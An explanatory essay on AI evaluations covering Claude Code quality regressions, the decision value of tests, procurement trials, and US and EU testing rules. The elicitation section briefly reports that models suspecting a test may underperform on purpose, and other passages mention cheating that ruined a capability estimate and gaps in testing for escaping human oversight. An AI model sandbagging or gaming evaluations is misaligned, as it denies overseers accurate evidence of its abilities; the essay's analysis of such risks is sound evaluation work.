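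A year later, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that led users to complain of worse results. Neither its evals nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems at first, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and users' reports were what finally allowed it to find and fix them. The causes were quite different:

| Change in 2026 | What the tests showed | What happened |
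|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, for faster answers | Slightly worse results, much less waiting | Users preferred better answers, so Anthropic reversed it on 7 April |
| 26 March: clear old reasoning after an hour's idleness | Passed code review, automated tests and staff use | A bug cleared it on every later turn. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April |
| 16 April: limit the length of messages | No regression in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evals included one with a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed it on 20 April |

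The evals did detect a loss from the March reduction in reasoning, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it, which more tests of ability wouldn't have shown. The clearing bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from employees. Only a test that waited an hour and then resumed the session would have had much chance of finding it. The length limit is the best argument for more evals, because a suitable one existed and Anthropic hadn't run it. A 3% drop on one eval in a large set could be chance, but it appeared in both of the models tested.

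Anthropic responded by strengthening both kinds of evidence. It now runs a broad set of evals whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and it promised to have more employees use the same version as the public. It will also release riskier changes to customers gradually.

### Words, money and real disagreements

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an eval. If an eval is any systematic test, an engineer who tries a new version for an afternoon hasn't run one. Anthropic's rule about retention among employees is closer to an eval, because it applies a fixed standard to every feature. Reibman's quality assurance would count as an eval by Husain and Shankar's definition. According to O'Reilly's summary of an interview, Aishwarya Naresh Reganti, who runs the consultancy LevelUp Labs, is among the critics of the word itself. Chaves sensibly asks whether teams should write their tests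 down, rather than trying to win the argument by calling all manual testing evaluation.

Nearly everyone involved also has something to sell. Husain and Shankar sell their course and have written a book, *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026). Chaves' company, LangWatch, sells eval tools, as does Arize. Anthropic sells models, and customers who can test a new model quickly can start paying for it sooner. Reibman's essay says that eval companies really make their money from logging. If that's true of Reibman's own company, AgentOps, the essay recommends what the company sells, even though it seems to attack the company's business.

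These interests don't settle who is right, and some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms and had nothing to sell. Builders differ over whether to write tests before or after seeing failures, how much to spend on them, and what to do when a score is good but an experienced tester is uneasy. *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (Khan, 2026) takes a middle position. Khan, who works at the coding-agent company Cline, warns that two models with similar scores can behave very differently, but still wants evals built from realistic tasks, provided that improvements in scores carry over to the actual product.

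### What a test is worth

A small calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a change to a product will either help by an amount $g$ or harm by the same amount, with equal odds. Releasing it untested is worth nothing on average. Now suppose an eval gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and the team releases the change only if the verdict is good. It will release a helpful change with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ and a harmful one with probability $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, so the average gain is

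$$0.4g-0.1g=0.3g$$

The test is therefore worth $0.3g$ minus its cost. Ai2's small models were roughly this accurate in practice, picking the better of two datasets about 80% of the time.

If the team is already 95% sure that the change helps, releasing it untested is worth $0.95g-0.05g=0.90g$. A good verdict wouldn't alter the plan. After a bad verdict, the chance that the change helps is still

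$$\frac{0.95\times0.2}{0.95\times0.2+0.05\times0.8}\approx0.83$$

so the team should release it anyway. The test changes no decision and is worth nothing. If the team obeyed it regardless, the average gain would fall to $0.75g$.

More generally, if the team is right to give the change a probability $p$ of helping, where $p$ is at least one half, and the test is right with probability $a$, the test is worth

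$$g\times\max(0,\;a-p)$$

before its cost. This supports the critics when builders use their own product all day and can undo a bad change by the afternoon. They may know more than a rough eval could tell them. It supports Husain and Shankar when builders aren't the users, as when engineers write software for doctors and have little basis for being sure of anything.

The value of testing also depends on the stakes, so a team can be quite sure of a change and still have good reason to test it. Suppose a bad change might delete customers' files, making the harm ten times as large as the benefit. If the team is 95% confident that the change is good, releasing it untested is worth $0.95g-0.5g=0.45g$. Using the same 80% test raises this to $0.76g-0.1g=0.66g$, so the test is now worth $0.21g$.

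Steve's question about the last decision that an eval changed is a version of this calculation, but it's a little too strict. A regression test for a rare disaster may pass for two years and still be worth running. Husain and Shankar suggest running tests that always pass less often, or retiring them, and phasing out the expensive ones first. But there is little reason to stop running a cheap test for a serious failure.

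A team's confidence also has to be justified. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. If a team is 95% sure that each change will help but only 65% do, a test that is right 80% of the time would be worth $0.15g$ per change, provided the team believed the test when it found a change harmful.

The calculation also assumes that the eval can detect the harm. OpenAI's evals had no specific test for flattery, and Anthropic's didn't reproduce the bug in idle sessions. An eval that would pass a change with or without such a fault can't alter the decision, however accurate it is about everything else. Adding more of the same tests wouldn't help, but a few days of use by different people might.

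### Evidence that evals improve products

Ai2 measured how often small tests lead to the right training decision, but the evidence about products is much weaker. *The Return of the Eval* reports that a team built its own eval system and improved an assistant's precision by more than 20 points, to 88%. The team measured this gain on its own test set and had no comparison group. Some of the gain may come from tuning to the test, and the team might have found some of the same faults without the eval system.

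The other accounts, for and against evals, are case histories and professional opinion. None of them compares similar teams that did and didn't write evals, so they don't measure how much evals improve a product or how much time evals save. A company with many small features could test this by randomly choosing which features get evals, then comparing complaints and development time.

A team can show that its score has risen and still have chosen the wrong score to improve. "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," Lambert wrote about benchmarks in October 2026, and the same is true of products. Anthropic faced this problem when it added web search to its Claude chatbot. If the eval had contained only questions that needed a search, a model that searched for everything could have got a perfect score. So the team also included questions the model should answer from memory,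 such as who founded Apple. The team needed many rounds of changes to the instructions and the eval to get the balance right.

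## The weight of evals in purchasing, release and regulation

Buyers and regulators who doubt a score can rarely read the transcripts, change the test or repair the product, as a product team can. They have to decide based on the developer's published results and whatever tests they can run from outside, and a mistake may harm them or the public far more than it harms the developer.

### How companies use public scores

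Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers as evidence that benchmark scores influence purchases. The survey appears to be the one that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that companies increasingly use public rankings such as Arena's as a first filter, then run their own tests and ask employees what they think. One buyer said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback."

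In the next round of the survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) disclose that the firm invests in OpenAI. They also say that the respondents were not a random sample and may come disproportionately from companies that are ahead in using AI. The earlier round probably deserves similar caution. It is reasonable evidence that many large companies look at public scores, but it doesn't show how many purchases depend on them.

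Other considerations can easily outweigh a few points on a benchmark. In the 2025 survey, security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy, and one executive said that most models were now good enough for most tasks. In 2026, 65% of companies preferred their existing suppliers or other established ones when they could use them, because they trusted these suppliers and found their products easier to buy and connect to existing systems.

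A bad first choice of model is also becoming harder to reverse. An agent may need many pages of instructions written for one model, and a company that switches has to rewrite and retest them. Companies therefore have good reason to test a product before building around it. But *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?*, Sierra Ventures' survey of more than 100 business leaders, reports that most teams have no systematic way to run evals at scale, especially for specialised work. Sierra Ventures is another investor, and it presents this gap as an opportunity for start-ups.

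### A three-point lead and a trial of 200 cases

Suppose a city council wants an AI assistant to answer residents' letters. Product A scores 80% on a public benchmark and product B scores 77%. The council picks 200 old letters at random, has both products answer them, and asks its staff to mark the answers without knowing which product wrote them.

Suppose the products differ on 30 letters, with A alone right on 18 and B alone right on 12. A again leads by 3 points, but the paired 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to +8.4 points, so the trial hasn't established that A is better. If the products disagree this often, the council would need about 1,300 letters for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference.

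The council still has to choose, and an inconclusive trial can help. If A really is 3 points better, it will come out ahead in about 86% of such trials. Choosing the wrong product would mean three more bad answers per hundred letters, which a lower price might justify.

A trial of 200 letters is enough to detect larger gaps. If B alone had been right on 23 letters and A alone on seven, B would lead by 8 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 13.3. That would be good reason to ignore the public ranking. Similarly, if the council needs at least 90% of answers to be right, it can reject a product that gets 160 of 200, because the interval for that score is roughly 74% to 86%.

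Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If neither product makes a dangerous mistake in 200 letters, such as telling someone with a gas leak to wait until Monday, the largest error rate $p$ that fits the result at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 1.5\%$. For a council that receives 10,000 letters a month, that could mean 150 dangerous answers a month. A pilot in which staff check every answer before it goes out would provide thousands more cases at little risk to residents. It would also include new kinds of letter that a sample from last year can't.

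### Federal purchasing rules and NIST's advice

In 2025, the White House budget office issued new rules on AI for US federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI before using it for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety, and to monitor it afterwards. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and studying the answers. A second memorandum, M-25-22, encourages agencies to use performance-based contracts. Under a third, M-26-04, agencies buying language models must ask the vendor for a model card, which usually describes a model's training, risks and test results. None of the three memoranda requires a minimum score on a public benchmark.

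More detailed advice comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The voluntary guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but hopes the practices will also inform purchases.

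The draft was still the current version in July, when *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on it. The network, whose ten members include the US, Britain and the European Union, tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they pick a benchmark. In its example, a company using AI to screen job applicants might care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and a single accuracy score wouldn't show which product suits it. The network also recommends reading some of the questions and checking any automated grader against human judgements.

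In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. This would help buyers who can't check every answer.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST released a draft of a second framework, AI 200-2, to help organisations build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights warns readers of the draft against treating a pass as the goal, which can create the wrong kind of confidence. The council's trial, which produced no dangerous answers in 200 letters, could easily create that kind of confidence.

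### From a test result to a release

Leading developers have written safety frameworks that connect test results to release decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lists dangerous abilities and describes the level at which each would need stronger safeguards. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as biology needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

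No test measures these levels directly. OpenAI can't let an amateur try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so it uses substitutes such as questions about laboratory work. An internal group reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. The framework therefore leaves a good deal to judgement in choosing the substitutes and interpreting the scores.

Eval results can become part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has warned that flawed evals can make such a case misleading. For example, unfair test items can make a model look safer than it is.

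A developer can apply stronger protections even when it is uncertain whether a model requires them, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for stronger protection against weapons misuse, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

A simple calculation supports this approach. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is dangerous without extra safeguards, $C$ the cost of adding them needlessly, and $L$ the loss from leaving them out when they were needed. The safeguards are worth adding if $pL > (1-p)C$, or

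$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the loss $L$ would be 99 times the cost $C$, the developer should add safeguards unless it is at least 99% sure the model is safe. An ambiguous test result does not justify that much confidence. $L$ is hard to estimate, and a developer that is behind its competitors may be tempted to set $L$ too low and $C$ too high.

### Why failing a test doesn't prove inability

Completing a hacking task without a shortcut shows that a model can do it, at least in those conditions, but failing shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given.

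An evaluation can miss an ability by chance alone. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each try. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$). A criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one. This difference matters most for tasks like breaking into a computer, where success is obvious. Someone trying to make a toxin might have no safe way to tell the one correct recipe from 999 wrong ones.

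A test's set-up can understate a model's ability by much more than luck does. Changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench problems about tenfold, and people outside a company may later find a better scaffold than the one its evaluators used. Evaluators call the search for a model's best performance "elicitation". The international network warns that too little elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, while too much tuning to one test can make it look more capable. Models that suspect they are being tested may also do worse on purpose.

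For this reason, a comparison that is fair for a buyer may be wrong for a safety evaluator. The network advises grading all models by the same standard but not necessarily giving them all the same prompt. If a model does poorly on a prompt that suits it badly, the result shows little about what it could do with a better one. A buyer who won't have time to write special prompts may reasonably want to see that result, but a safety evaluator shouldn't rely on it.

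Evaluators can still gather good evidence that a model lacks an ability. They can make the task easier by giving hints, supplying the first few steps or removing the safety training that makes the model refuse. If the model fails even then, a criminal is much less likely to succeed with it. Evaluators can also set the threshold for safeguards below the score they consider dangerous. If better scaffolds have typically added 15 points to a test within a year of release, and a score of 60% would be dangerous, the developer could require safeguards at 45%. This margin will sometimes hold back a harmless model, and past gains may not predict future ones, but it allows for the known tendency of scores to rise as scaffolds improve.

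Another approach, the uplift study, measures what people can do with the model's help by comparing them with people using, say, only an internet search. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on draft guidance for such studies. Uplift studies come closer to measuring the real risk than a quiz does, but they are slow. A small study can also miss a rare participant who would succeed, so the same caution about failures applies.

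### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025.

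A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. It covers four main risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluations under the code need internal validity (the result doesn't come from a fault in the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (someone else can get it again). Under the code, developers should also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

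These are sensible standards, and a typical public benchmark would struggle to meet them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such benchmarks cover the right subjects. The researchers had a Gemini model compare 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the code's list of 13 abilities and nine tendencies. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question could count under several headings.

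No question tested whether a model could escape human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research unaided. Only 31 tested hacking, and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 597 questions that people had also labelled, the Gemini model's labels matched theirs well, scoring 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

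The high numbers are less trustworthy. Prandi and colleagues counted most factual questions as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false statement. More than 80% of these questions came from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The study used 115,700 MMLU questions, but nearly 100,000 of them are practice questions that come with the dataset, and the test itself has about 14,000. The study also reports 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions on hallucination, bias and other loosely related subjects. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

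The choice of benchmarks matters even more. All six are question-and-answer tests. The researchers left out coding tests because they saw them as having little to do with safety, although OpenAI has used SWE-bench to help judge whether a model could act on its own. They also left out SecureBio, even though their list shows that both OpenAI and Anthropic report results on it. Nor do the six include the hacking tests that CAISI and AISI run.

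Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also use specialised outside evaluators, often confidentially, but argue that this testing isn't part of public accountability. That is a fair complaint about disclosure. The study shows that a regulator would learn almost nothing about loss of control from a model's MMLU score, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

New tests have begun to fill some of the gaps. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISSI is the new name of CAISI.) *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gathers results relevant to the European code and shows which ones are missing, because a single total could hide that one of the risks had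 not been tested.

### Pre-release testing in the United States

In the US, by contrast, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

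On 3 August, the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

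The government has a good argument for keeping its test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers might learn from them. Secrecy about the rules is much harder to justify. If developers don't know what a result leads to, they can't plan for it, and outsiders can't tell whether the government held back a model because of a test or for some other reason. The government could publish the abilities it tests for, the kind of evidence it accepts and the consequences of each result without revealing any of the questions.

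California relies more on disclosure. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. Outsiders can question a published summary, but they can't use it to spot a flawed test unless the developer describes the test in detail.

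### How much a score should decide

The main argument for giving evals a lot of weight is that without them, buyers would have to rely on sales presentations, and regulators on assurances from the companies they regulate. A score from a public test lets both compare several products at once, often for little money, and gives critics something to check. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench, for example, found 82 faulty items, a kind of check that isn't possible on a promise that a model is good at coding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about government, saying that people shouldn't accept high-stakes results from AI on faith in institutions alone.

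Critics reply that a score's meaning changes once something important depends on it. If a buyer requires 80%, a vendor has a strong reason to raise its product from 79% to 81% and little reason to fix faults the test doesn't cover. In safety testing, a developer instead benefits from a low score, and it can get one by trying only one basic scaffold, without falsifying anything.

Independent testing removes much of this conflict of interest. NIST's new evaluation programme, which Kelley (2026) describes in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, grades models on data that developers haven't seen. It will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But independent evaluators still need the developer's permission and enough time, and METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own benchmark results when cheating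 ruined its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ganhotra's proposed audit trail would help, because an outsider with little access could at least see how the developer had checked its tests.

Public tests can miss local needs. Fortune (2025) points out that scores in graduate-level science and school mathematics do little to help a company choose a customer-service chatbot. The company can still use those scores to draw up a shortlist, then run a trial like the council's. A small organisation may not have the staff for a trial, but several with similar needs could share one set of private cases.

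Buyers can also write their tests into the contract. Suppose the council's vendor promises that 90% of answers will be right, and staff mark a fresh random sample of 200 every quarter. A penalty for any score below 90% would be unfair, because a product with exactly 90% accuracy would score below that almost half the time by chance. If the penalty applies only below 172 correct answers (86%), that product would trigger it in about 3% of quarters. A product whose accuracy had slipped to 80% would trigger it about 98% of the time. The vendor must not be able to pick the sample, and the council needs the right to end the contract if the product keeps failing.

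Regular checks like these also catch changes that no test before purchase could, such as an update that makes the product worse. They work well when mistakes are visible and the council can correct them, but they are much less useful against rare, irreversible harm. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall them when someone finds a dangerous use, so tests before release have to count for more.

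Even tests required before public release may come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before release, and a rule that requires testing only before the public gets access would not cover that period.
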